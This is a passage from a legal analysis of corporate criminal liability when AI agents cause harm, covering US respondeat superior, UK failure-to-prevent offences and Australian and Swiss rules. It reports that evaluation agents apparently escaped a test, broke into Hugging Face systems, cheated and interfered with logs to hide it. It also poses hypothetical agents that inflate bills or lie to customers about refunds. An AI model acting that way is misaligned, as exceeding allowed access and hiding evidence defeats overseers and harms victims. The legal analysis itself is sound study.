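Thomas mainly criticises respondeat superior for missing the crimes most characteristic of organisations. The rule normally requires one individual to have committed every element of the offence, while companies are designed to divide work among many people. A company can therefore do something that looks deliberate from the outside even though no employee knew enough to be guilty.

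Some courts have tried to solve this problem by adding together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and other employees knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction and upheld a fine of $1.24 million. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up employees' duties, and should not escape liability by doing so.

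The offence also required the bank to have acted wilfully. The jury could find that it had if an employee had wilfully failed to do what was needed to file the reports, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. The judges did not combine several employees' intentions to establish wilfulness.

A different appeals court took a stricter view in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The company advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission while allegedly having undisclosed conflicts of interest. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that requires a false claim to be made "knowingly". The trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew, and the appeals court set the verdict aside. The court did not think a company could be shown to have known its claims were false just because several employees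 each innocently knew one fact, when nobody knew that the claims were false.

The decision does not overrule *Bank of New England*, which came from a different circuit and concerned a criminal statute. The two can be reconciled if a court combines only employees' knowledge of facts, and requires separate proof that somebody was at fault or that the organisation was flagrantly indifferent. That limit would be sensible, since without it a failure in internal communication could make a large company guilty of fraud.

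Different groups of OpenAI staff dealt with the warning signs between May and early July. Their combined knowledge might show that OpenAI knew its agents could get out of the test, but not that anybody knew the agents were about to enter Hugging Face's systems. It also would not establish the intentional access that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires, because several people's awareness of a risk, even when combined, is not an intention.

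### Facts that only the logs contain

Suppose a nurse at the hospital knows that a consultation lasted ten minutes, and a billing clerk knows that the hospital charged for an hour. Neither knows that the bill is false. Under *Bank of New England*, a court could combine the two facts and find that the hospital knew the bill was false. If an AI agent replaces the clerk, the nurse still knows the length of the consultation, but the amount billed may appear only in the agent's log, so the court would have less human knowledge to combine.

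No US court appears to have decided whether facts in an unread AI log can count as the hospital's knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that the hospital created the log, can search it at any time and relies on the agent's work to get paid. It would be odd if replacing a clerk with software reduced what the hospital is taken to know.

But *Bank of New England* concerned what employees knew, not what a company's logs recorded. A rule that a company knows everything stored on its computers would also do far more than replace the clerk's knowledge. According to Liu, the agents on OpenAI's message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all of these counted as corporate knowledge, OpenAI would have known of the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as an agent posted about it, even if no human could have read the messages in time. Chris Painter of METR also told senators that the agents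 had tried to interfere with logs to hide their cheating, so some records may have been misleading.

The better view is that an unread log is not knowledge, although it may help to prove what somebody should have known. But if the hospital's software alerts the clerk's former supervisor that the bill and the appointment do not match, and the supervisor reads the alert, a court can include the supervisor's knowledge in the ordinary way. Someone who deliberately leaves the alert unopened because they suspect what it contains may be wilfully blind.

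### Software cannot be the guilty employee

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law published by the American Law Institute in 2006, says that a computer program cannot be an agent, because only persons can. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court does not have to follow the *Restatement*, but would need a good reason to depart from it.

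If an AI agent is an instrument, the bills it sends are the hospital's, just as a letter from the hospital's printer would be. But no person has guilty knowledge or intention that a court can impute to the hospital. Respondeat superior still works when an employee deliberately uses the software to commit a crime, or is reckless and recklessness is enough for the offence.

Suppose the Portland hotel had never joined the boycott and had used an AI agent for its purchasing. The manager told the agent to consider only price, quality and service, but it threatened suppliers anyway because threats produced discounts. In 1972 the manager's instruction was no defence, because a human employee had disobeyed it. With an AI agent there is no disobedient employee, and the same instruction becomes good evidence that nobody at the hotel intended the threats.

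Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Peterson and Nolette accept this as a general statement, but the hotel example shows that it may help a prosecutor little. The Sherman Act would still apply to the hotel, but giving the purchasing job to an AI agent would remove the person a prosecutor would have relied on.

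### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

In testimony quoted by Johnson, Paul Ohm told senators on 30 September 2026 that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The substitution assumes that the agents have the legal status of employees and that they have states of mind. It turns the agent's description of the attack as "arguably unauthorized" into an employee's admission, and the interference with logs into a guilty person's attempt to hide a crime. Those inferences would be fair about people, who usually know why they write and do such things, but a court cannot draw them about software.

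Even with both assumptions, the edited report would be a confession only by the employees, and a prosecutor would still have to connect their crime to the company. It would probably be easy to prove that they acted within the scope of their work, because OpenAI had assigned them to break into software, although it had not authorised where or how they did it.

Intent to benefit the company would be harder to prove. These employees would have cheated on their employer's test and then hidden it from their employer. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and cheating made the measurement less accurate. A prosecutor could argue that the employees also wanted their project to succeed, and courts accept mixed motives. The defence would compare them to the disloyal employees in *Standard Oil*. The prosecutor might well win, given how little benefit courts usually require, but substituting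 employees for the models does not settle whether the intent requirement is met.

The comparison still illustrates well the gap between what happened and what prosecutors can charge, and Ohm seems to have meant it that way. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he told the subcommittee the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit the use of hacking laws. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack.

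Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, compared AI agents to products instead of employees and said that people who make a product recklessly should be responsible for the damage it does. Roll Call reports that his planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. An advantage of this approach is that humans make those decisions, so a court would not have to look for a state of mind in the software.

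### Diamantis's proposals

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed ways to make something like Ohm's substitution legally valid. In a 2019 post on the Oxford Law Blogs, he warned that the current rule rewards companies for replacing employees with algorithms. A safe algorithm takes years to build and test, so if companies face less liability for harm caused by software than for harm caused by staff, they have a reason to automate before the software is ready.

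It is hard to know how strong that incentive is. Companies also automate to save money, and they can still face civil claims and bad publicity when the software fails. But the problem exists even if the incentive is weak, because a company that automates only to save money gets the same protection from criminal liability.

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) addresses the missing state of mind by borrowing the extended mind thesis from philosophy. The thesis holds that a person's mind can include outside aids to thought, such as an address file or a calculator. He argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

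Diamantis would treat a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as having the same state of mind as a company whose human employees showed the same pattern of behaviour. For example, a trading firm's software might have access to confidential news about takeovers and repeatedly buy shares just before the announcements. If human traders had done that, a jury could infer that they were knowingly using the news, and under Diamantis's approach it could draw the same conclusion about the firm.

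Liability normally requires an act as well. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, gives the example of Wanda Holbrook, a worker at a car plant. In 2015 a robot bypassed its safety protocols, entered an off-limits area and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but could not simply allege that one of them had killed her. He had to find an earlier careless act that had indirectly caused her death.

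The law treats employees' acts as the company's because the company controls its employees and benefits from what they do. Diamantis argues that, for the same reasons, an algorithm's conduct should count as the company's own if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it.

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that a company employs an algorithm if the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes criminal or civil harm, the company would be liable as though a human employee had caused it. Prosecutors could then use the existing rules about employees, so lawmakers would not have to write new ones for machines.

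The hospital would probably count as the billing agent's employer under this test, because it sets the goal, can switch the agent off and keeps the money. The developer that supplies the agent might also count as an employer if it can change the underlying model and earns a fee for each bill. A court would then have to decide whether both companies were liable for the same false bill, or whether one had so much more control that it alone was liable.

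Whether OpenAI controlled its agents during the Hugging Face intrusion depends on what control means. OpenAI did not have effective control over them while they were attacking another company. If the test required control at that moment, it would not be met in the cases that worry people most. But an employer is still an employer when a worker disobeys. If the power to design, instruct and stop the agents is enough, OpenAI had substantial control over them.

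OpenAI also benefited from running the agents because it wanted the test results, which would help to make them employed algorithms. Even if courts then treated the agents as employees and applied respondeat superior in full, a prosecutor would still face the difficulty of showing that the break-in itself was intended to benefit OpenAI.

### Objections to the repair

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls the proposal "an elegant repair" but prefers a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. He objects to the proposal partly because an AI system can act but has no state of mind.

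Diamantis infers a company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether humans or algorithms produced the pattern. He does not claim that software has a mind. Slabe answers that such a pattern may be difficult to prove, and that investigating an advanced AI system is complex and expensive.

The difficulty will vary. If the hospital's agent makes 50 errors and each is an honest slip, equally likely to favour the hospital or the government, the chance that all 50 favour the hospital is about one in 10¹⁵. An auditor could show a pattern like that without knowing how the software works. In the Hugging Face case, Cohen and colleagues report roughly 17,000 recorded actions, so there would be plenty of evidence of a pattern even though there was only one intrusion. Drawing a conclusion from one misleading message to an investor would be much harder.

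A deeper problem is that the pattern serves a different purpose when the actor is software. If a clerk always overcharges, the pattern is evidence of dishonesty, but the jury may acquit if it believes the clerk's explanation that a supervisor supplied the wrong price list. An AI agent has no dishonesty to prove or disprove, so the pattern replaces the state of mind instead of being evidence of it. In effect, Diamantis proposes a new fault element, which is satisfied when a company's software behaves as a guilty human would.

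That might be a good rule, but Congress rather than the courts should adopt it. Judges extended respondeat superior beyond the Elkins Act without waiting for Congress, but they were still imputing knowledge that people actually had. Treating software as having intended a crime would be a much larger step.

Slabe also objects that treating AI agents as employees would make a company's precautions irrelevant to its guilt. Under respondeat superior, a company with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none if their employees commit the same crime.

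Diamantis can answer that this is what equal treatment means. Western International Hotels could not rely on its instructions to a human purchasing agent as a defence, so a company that uses software should not be treated more leniently. He also argues that companies are in the best position to correct employees who misbehave, and that liability gives them a reason to correct their algorithms too. Thomas would add that prosecutors' discretion already prevents most of the unfair cases the rule allows in theory.

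These replies are weaker for AI agents than for staff. When an employee ignores a careful employer's instructions, the court at least attributes a real person's crime to the company. If software does something nobody intended and the company could not reasonably have prevented, a conviction for an intentional crime would misdescribe what happened. A prosecutor's decision not to bring charges also protects a company less securely than a defence would, because the next prosecutor may decide differently.

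Requiring proof of a pattern would give careful companies some protection. Suppose the hospital improves its agent until it inflates one bill in 20,000 instead of one in 200. If the errors are independent, there is still a 39% chance of at least one inflated bill in a batch of 10,000. If the law treated every such bill as a knowing fraud by an employee, the hospital would face a serious risk of conviction despite cutting its error rate a hundredfold. Under Diamantis's approach, a court should instead treat one inflated bill among 10,000 like a clerk's slip.

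## Testing the failure-to-prevent offences and the company's precautions

Western International Hotels had twice told its purchasing agent not to take part in the Portland boycott, but under respondeat superior those instructions were no defence. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a company's instructions, training and checks can decide the case, because the company's offence is failing to prevent a crime rather than committing it. But the prosecution must first prove that an associated person committed the crime, and an AI agent cannot be that person.

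### Why nobody senior need have known

EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud*, by a former Serious Fraud Office lawyer, explains that Parliament created the bribery offence partly because companies can insulate their most senior people from wrongdoing.

In the UK's first deferred prosecution agreement, in 2015, Standard Bank accepted that it had failed to prevent bribery by executives of a sister bank in Tanzania. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) did not allege that anyone at Standard Bank had knowingly taken part, so the bank could not have been held liable under the directing-mind test.

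Only the company can commit a failure-to-prevent offence. Prosecutors can separately charge whoever committed the base offence, but not a manager who merely failed to stop it. A government factsheet, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, explains that ministers thought it disproportionate to prosecute individuals who neither consented to the crime nor knew of it.

### The bribery, tax and fraud offences

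Parliament created the bribery offence in section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*. It added two tax offences in 2017 (summarised in Mayer Brown, 2025) and a fraud offence in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which covers fraud committed since 1 September 2025. Australia adopted the same design for foreign bribery in September 2024, in section 70.5A of its Criminal Code.

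| Offence | Which companies | Base offence by an associated person | Intended benefit | Precautions that give a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery (UK, 2010) | Any size | Bribing another person | Business or a business advantage for the company | Adequate procedures |
| Tax (UK, 2017) | Any size | Criminally helping someone to evade UK or foreign tax | None required | Reasonable procedures |
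| Fraud (UK, 2023) | Large only | A fraud offence listed in the Act | A benefit to the company or its clients | Reasonable procedures |
| Foreign bribery (Australia, 2024) | Any size | Bribing a foreign public official | Profit or gain for the company | Adequate procedures |

The bribery offence covers foreign companies that carry on any part of their business in the UK, as the explanatory notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* confirm. The tax offences apply only if a taxpayer evades tax and an associated person knowingly helps. Suppose a wealth manager's AI agent designs a scheme that hides a client's income. The client may be guilty of evasion, but the wealth manager is not guilty of a failure-to-prevent offence unless a human working for it knowingly helped.

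The fraud offence applies to organisations that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. A parent company counts the figures for its whole group. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), confirms that NHS trusts can qualify, so the offence will cover many English hospitals.

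Only people with contracts of service count as employees. A company with 300 staff, turnover of £50 million and assets of £10 million is large enough for the offence to apply. If it replaces 60 of the staff with AI agents, it will fall outside the offence once it has been below the threshold for a financial year, even if it sends customers more messages than before. Ministers can change the thresholds or abolish the size limit by regulation.

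### Benefit, victims and the burden of proof

The person who commits the fraud must intend to benefit the company or its clients, directly or indirectly. The company does not have to gain anything, and the benefit does not have to be the main motive. The Home Office gives the example of a salesperson who mis-sells products to earn commission. The commission depends on the company's sales, so a court can infer that the salesperson also intended to benefit the company.

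According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2025), guidance on the offence from UK Finance (2025), the trade association for banks, suggests that there may be reasonable doubt about whether a fraudster intended to benefit the firm if they knew or suspected that it would probably have to reimburse the victim. The Home Office considers a legal duty to repay irrelevant if it would arise only once somebody discovered the fraud. The Home Office's view is more convincing because fraudsters do not usually expect to be caught. UK Finance also accepts that the official guidance prevails if the two conflict.

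A company is not guilty of failing to prevent a fraud meant to benefit its clients if the company was the victim or intended victim. For example, a bank can rely on this exception if its employee helps a client use false documents to borrow from the bank. Damage to a company's reputation when a fraud becomes public does not make it a victim.

The prosecution must prove the base fraud beyond reasonable doubt, whether or not it charges the person responsible. The company must then prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, by showing that it more likely than not had reasonable procedures when the fraud took place. It can instead argue that it was reasonable to have none, but the Home Office warns that a company will rarely be able to justify not having assessed the risk.

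### Why an AI agent cannot commit the base offence

Software cannot commit the fraud that section 199 requires, because it cannot be dishonest. This would be true even if a court were willing to extend the word "agent" beyond persons. The Home Office says that "agent" typically includes anyone with authority to enter into contracts for the company, which superficially describes software that books flights or buys stock.

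UK Finance reaches the same conclusion about trading algorithms and other automated systems. Macfarlanes' *Financial Services Firms Take Note* (2025) reports an exception where somebody has deliberately programmed the system to commit fraud, because the programmer is then the fraudster, using the software as a tool. But "programmed" is too narrow for AI agents. A finance director who tells a billing agent to "find another way" may have used it to commit fraud without programming anything.

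### When an employee uses the agent

WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a listed company that uses AI to draft its half-year announcement. The draft says an important project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows the parties haven't signed the contract but thinks they almost certainly will. The director approves the announcement to raise the share price, and assumes the company could blame the software for any error. The negotiations then collapse.

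WilmerHale think the origin of the error would be largely irrelevant, because the company made the statement its own by releasing it. A jury would ask whether ordinary decent people would consider the director's conduct dishonest, given what the director knew. The director knew that the contract did not yet exist, so the case would be strong even if a human had written the draft. The AI system mainly adds evidence, because its records may contain the director's instructions. A request for "a positive investor update" could help show what the director wanted. WilmerHale cite behavioural research suggesting that people find it easier to be dishonest through AI, especially when they specify only an outcome.

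A finance director is also a senior manager, so prosecutors could rely on section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act instead. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026), a review of the offence's first year, points out that this will often be easier. Failure to prevent matters most when the guilty person is too junior for section 250 or works outside the company.

Suppose instead that a junior assistant approves the announcement without checking it, knowing from training that the software sometimes invents figures. WilmerHale suggest that prosecutors could treat this as a choice to go ahead despite a real risk that the statement was misleading, and as evidence of dishonesty. That is plausible if the assistant had noticed a suspicious figure and wanted investors to believe it. But an assistant who skipped the check to get home on time was careless, and may not have intended anybody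 to gain or lose money. Without that intent there would be no base offence, however badly the company had trained its staff.

Helping or encouraging a listed fraud also counts as a base offence. Section 199 uses the traditional words "aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring", which ordinarily require somebody to have committed the main offence. UK Finance's guidance is therefore doubtful where it suggests that this base offence could apply even if nobody went on to commit the fraud. The separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime, in the Serious Crime Act 2007, are not on the list. An employee who instructs software to make false statements is not encouraging a crime, because software cannot commit one. Any offence by the employee would be using the software to commit fraud.

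### When an outside vendor supplies the agent

A vendor is an associated person only while it performs services "for or on behalf of" the company. The Home Office excludes vendors that provide goods, and those that provide services *to* the company, such as its external lawyers and accountants. A developer that licenses a billing agent to a hospital is therefore probably not associated with the hospital, but a contractor that runs the hospital's whole billing department with its own AI agents probably is. A court must look at all the circumstances, even if the contract calls both suppliers.

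Somebody at the contractor must still have committed fraud. When the associated person is itself a company, the Home Office expects that somebody to be a senior manager or directing mind, so a dishonest engineer might not be enough. Prosecutors could argue that the engineer personally performed services for the hospital, but the Home Office rejects a similar argument about the staff of a franchise holder. If the contractor earns a percentage of the hospital's receipts, an intention to benefit the hospital should be easy to infer, as it is with the salesperson on commission.

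A vendor might also know that its agent deceives people and sell it anyway. Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed or meant for fraud. That offence is not on section 199's list, so a prosecutor relying on section 199 would have to show that the vendor took part in a particular fraud or helped someone else commit it, and that the vendor was an associated person.

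### When the agent deceives customers unprompted

Suppose a large online retailer tells its AI agent to reduce refunds, and the agent starts falsely telling customers that they have no right to return faulty goods. Nobody at the retailer asked for this or knows about it. There is no base offence, so the retailer is not guilty of failing to prevent one. A court would not reach the question of reasonable procedures, even if the retailer had never tested the agent, limited what it could do or kept a record of its messages.

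If a customer service manager learns from the complaints what the agent is doing and keeps it running so that the retailer can keep the money, there may be a base offence from that day. The retailer would then need its defence, which might succeed if complaints were also supposed to go to an independent team that could stop the agent, and the manager hid them from that team.

Staff could therefore become guilty of the base offence if a retailer reads its complaints, whereas if it ignores them, prosecutors may have no base offence to rely on. The failure-to-prevent offence should give companies a reason to supervise their operations, but when an agent misbehaves unprompted, it gives them little reason to do so and some reason not to.

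### Reckless statements to investors are not on the list

The base offences in England and Wales are fraud, taking part in a fraudulent business, obtaining services dishonestly, cheating the public revenue, false accounting, false statements by company directors and fraudulent trading. Clifford Chance's *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (2024) sets out what each requires. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which covers reckless statements to investors, is not a base offence.

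The nearest listed offence is false statements by company directors, in section 19 of the Theft Act 1968. The director must know that the statement is or may be misleading, and must intend to deceive the company's members or creditors. Recklessness is not enough. Someone considering buying their first shares is neither a member nor a creditor. Cheating the public revenue can involve deliberately taking a risk, but only with tax, and the person must know they have no right to take it.

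The finance director who recklessly relies on a weekly spot check might still make the company guilty through section 250, though this depends on the disputed question of who made the statements. If a junior investor relations officer is just as reckless, neither section 250 nor section 199 applies.

Ministers can add offences to the list, but each new one must involve dishonesty, resemble the existing ones or be one of three money laundering offences. Ministers could perhaps argue that the section 89 offence is similar enough. Hacking offences look too different, so making a company liable for failing to prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably require an Act of Parliament. Even then, the company would be liable only if somebody had committed the hacking offence.

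### What reasonable procedures would require for AI agents

The Home Office guidance sets out six principles for preventing fraud. It says little about AI, except that new technologies may create opportunities for fraud and might also help detect it. But the principles adapt quite easily to AI.

| Principle | For AI agents | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level commitment | A named senior owner with the budget and power to stop the agent | Minutes of decisions to launch, restrict or stop it |
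| Risk assessment | Tests for unlawful shortcuts under realistic targets | Results, including failures, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| Proportionate procedures | Limits on permissions and human approval for risky actions | Settings and a history of changes |
| Due diligence | Checks on vendors and contractors, with a right to audit them | Contracts and notices of model changes |
| Communication | Training for people who instruct agents or approve their work | Training records and concerns that staff raised |
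| Monitoring and review | Retained logs, checks of outputs and new tests after changes | Alerts, and what people did about them |

Section 199 limits how far these precautions can help a company in court, because it defines prevention procedures as those designed to prevent *associated persons* from committing fraud. A test that stops the hospital's agent from inflating bills unprompted does not prevent an offence, because no person was going to commit one. The test becomes relevant if the hospital also uses it to stop managers from exploiting the agent's tendency to inflate bills. A company should therefore consider both what its agent might do and how its people might exploit that.

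The Home Office suggests looking for opportunity, motive and rationalisation, which together make fraud more likely. An agent that can send thousands of bills without approval creates an opportunity, and a target that honest billing cannot meet creates a motive. WilmerHale's finance director, who expected to blame the software, already had a rationalisation. Instructing the agent not to break the law addresses none of these. Lowering the target may do more, and it requires no spending on software.

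A named owner is useful only if that person can act. The Home Office expects somebody to remain responsible when staff leave or fall ill, and many AI agents also run overnight. OpenAI's on-call staff left the evaluation running after the alert on 27 June. A company could instead let anyone on call pause an agent on suspicion and require the owner's approval to restart it, since an unnecessary pause of an hour usually does little harm.

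Tests should use the targets the agent will face in practice. If the hospital tests its agent with a modest target and then raises it by a fifth, the old results may no longer be reliable. The Home Office considers it best practice for people who did not write the fraud prevention plan to test it. It says companies typically review their risk assessments every two years. That is much too infrequent for software a vendor may update several times a year, and WilmerHale sensibly recommends a new review after any material change to a model or its use.

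Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent some frauds. The hospital could let its agent suggest billing codes but not change them after a doctor has approved them. It should also not let one agent both prepare and approve a bill, for the same reason that companies separate these duties among staff. A second agent is a weak substitute for a human approver if it runs on the same model as the first, because the two agents may make the same mistake or follow the same misleading instruction.

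Checking a random sample of outputs often reveals a problem but does little to stop it. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 10,000 bills are false. If staff check 200 at random before sending them, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one false bill. If they check 500, the chance rises to 92%, but on average they would catch only two or three of the 50. If the false bills charge for more time than the appointment lasted, an automatic hold on every such bill would work much better.

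Logs should let an investigator connect each action to a person. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era* recommends recording, among other things, which agent acted and for which user. WilmerHale also recommends keeping instructions, drafts, edits and approvals. These records may help the prosecution prove the base fraud. But once the prosecution has proved it, the company must prove its defence, and a company that deleted its logs will find it hard to show that anybody was checking them.

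How much a company must do depends on how much control it has. The Home Office expects more control over employees than over outsourced workers. A company can watch and restrict an agent it runs more closely than it could any employee, so a court could reasonably expect substantial precautions. But the company may have little influence over how a large developer trains the underlying model. UK Finance treats contractual controls as the minimum and recommends other precautions where a company lacks the bargaining power to get those controls. A hospital that cannot inspect the model can still restrict which records the agent may edit.

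None of this guarantees an acquittal. A company that strictly follows the official guidance may still be convicted if it has ignored a risk particular to its business. But a fraud does not prove that the precautions were unreasonable, since the defence is needed only when a fraud has happened.

### The US Justice Department's questions

The Home Office says that international companies may use the US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to test their controls. The Department wrote it for prosecutors and added questions about AI in September 2024. Under these additions, prosecutors should ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, how it limits unintended consequences, and how it guards against deliberate or reckless misuse by insiders. They should also ask whether the company checks that its AI systems are reliable and used only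 for their intended purpose, and who is accountable for them.

These questions are more specific than the Home Office's. They also cover the retailer's refund agent better, because an AI agent can have unintended consequences without any employee being dishonest. One is what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI. Even if the hospital's agent makes fewer errors than its human coders did, the hospital should compare the direction of the errors, because staff may have undercharged as often as they overcharged.

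Another factor in the guidance is whether a company spends far more on technology for making money than on technology for detecting misconduct. A hospital that buys an advanced agent to maximise its receipts, but has only one clerk with a spreadsheet to check them, would find that imbalance hard to justify.

British prosecutors make a similar assessment before trial. CMS reports that, under the SFO's guidance, having policies and controls does not by itself make a company's compliance programme effective.

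### What the enforcement record shows about precautions

Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, was the first company to contest the bribery offence before a jury. Its managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to win contracts worth about £6 million. A new chief executive discovered this, and the company reported itself. At trial in 2018, Skansen argued that a small firm did not need elaborate procedures. It relied on its general policies about honesty, its contracts, and the financial controls that had stopped a further payment. The jury convicted the company, but the judge imposed no penalty because it was dormant and had no money.

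*R v Skansen* suggests that telling agents to behave honestly may not be enough if it is a company's main precaution. The case establishes little more than that because no appeal court considered it. The firm's controls may also have looked especially weak because its managing director paid the bribes.

Most other bribery cases have ended in deferred prosecution agreements. In May 2026 a judge approved one with the manufacturer Ultra Electronics after an eight-year investigation. According to Trowers & Hamlins, the company reported suspected corruption in 2018 involving its use of intermediaries in Oman and Algeria, and the SFO blamed weaknesses in its compliance framework. Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and to report on its compliance programme for three years. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) describes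 it as only the twelfth such agreement since they were introduced.

These agreements show what prosecutors consider inadequate, but a company that settles has not made them prove their case. WilmerHale note that accepting that a bribe took place is very different from making the prosecution prove every element to a jury. The difference would matter even more with an AI agent, because a company keen to settle might accept that a base offence took place when no identifiable person had committed one.

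More contested cases may be coming. In 2025, the SFO charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribery. Mondaq's *SFO update* (2025) noted that a trial would be the first time a jury had considered such a charge from the SFO, because the Crown Prosecution Service had brought the Skansen case. Mayer Brown reported the first prosecution under the tax offences in August 2025, almost eight years after they came into force.

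Clifford Chance found no publicised case under the fraud offence in its first year, and no prosecutor appears to have announced a charge under it by early December 2026. In late November the SFO charged eight people over an alleged £251 million fraud at London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed seven years earlier (Prickett, 2026, *UK Serious Fraud Office charges eight people for $329M fraud*). The offence could not apply because the firm failed before section 199 came into force. If investigations into more recent frauds take as long, a jury may not decide what counts as reasonable procedures for an AI agent until the 2030s.

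## Rules that need no guilty individual

The online retailer whose refund agent lied to customers unprompted was not guilty of failing to prevent fraud, because no human had committed fraud. The senior-manager rule and respondeat superior would not apply either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent may do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

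A few countries already judge some companies by how they are run instead of looking for a guilty employee. Lawmakers wrote these laws with large human organisations in mind, and most of them still depend on a human being involved at some point.

### Corporate culture as fault

Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to attribute a state of mind to a company based on its culture. Under section 12.3, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the board or a senior manager. A prosecutor can also prove it by showing that the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule,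 course of conduct or practice across the company or in the part where the conduct took place.

Suppose the retailer paid its refunds team a bonus whenever costs fell and never followed up complaints. A court could find that this practice led to the lies, and so hold the company at fault without identifying a dishonest manager. Under the Code, a company can avoid liability by proving due diligence if the case rests on a senior manager's conduct, but not if it rests on culture. Good precautions would still be evidence of a better culture.

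Australian law can convict a company without a guilty human mind, but the prosecution must still show that somebody did the act. Section 12.2 makes a company responsible for what an employee, agent or officer does within the scope of their work or authority, and software is none of these. A prosecutor could argue that the employee who launched the refund agent made its false statements, or that the company made them itself. But one factor in judging a company's culture is whether the person who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to approve it. This suggests that the drafters assumed a human offender, so the law may still require a human act.

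The rule has applied to federal offences generally since 2001, but the Australian Law Reform Commission reported in 2020 that prosecutors had rarely used it. Parliament had also excluded many financial services offences, where the rule might have been most useful. There is very little case law on how much evidence of a bad culture a court would require.

### Deaths caused by bad management

The UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does not require any individual to have committed a crime. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care that it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior managers managed or organised those activities must also have been a substantial element in the breach. The jury must consider any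 breach of health and safety law, and may consider attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices that probably encouraged it.

In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, after a trial pit collapsed on a young geologist, Alexander Wright. The judge fined it £385,000. The company was convicted even though the court had halted a separate case against its director because he was seriously ill.

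Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent adjust the doses on its infusion pumps, its senior managers decide to skip the safety tests, and a patient dies of an overdose. An individual manager could rely on *R v Rose* to argue that nothing they knew at the time pointed to a risk of death. That argument would help the hospital much less, because the hospital's guilt depends on how it introduced and supervised the agent, not on what one person knew.

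If the patient survives, prosecutors can use section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It requires employers to protect people other than their staff from risks to health and safety, so far as is reasonably practicable, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Neither Act requires a guilty human, but both are about physical safety, so they would not cover false bills, false statements about refunds or a break-in that only exposed data.

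### Switzerland's missing offender

Under Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, if somebody commits a crime in the course of a company's business and poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the crime to a particular person, the company is guilty instead. The maximum fine is 5 million francs. For a short list of crimes that includes bribery and money laundering, the company can be guilty whether or not prosecutors identify the individual, if it failed to take all reasonable and necessary organisational measures to prevent the crime.

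Both rules assume that a human committed the crime. In 2016 the Federal Supreme Court cleared Swiss Post, whose Solothurn branch had paid out 4.6 million francs of fraud proceeds in cash. The prosecution had not established that any employee had laundered money with the necessary state of mind, and poor controls were not enough to convict the company without that proof. Article 102 can therefore apply when prosecutors cannot tell which employee committed the crime, but not when an AI agent has replaced all the employees who could have committed it.

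### Reading intention from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a way to find a company's intention without looking for a person who had it. Under her theory of systems intentionality, a company reveals its intentions through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. A court would infer a system's purpose from how it is built and what it does in operation, and would give much less weight to its designers' private thoughts.

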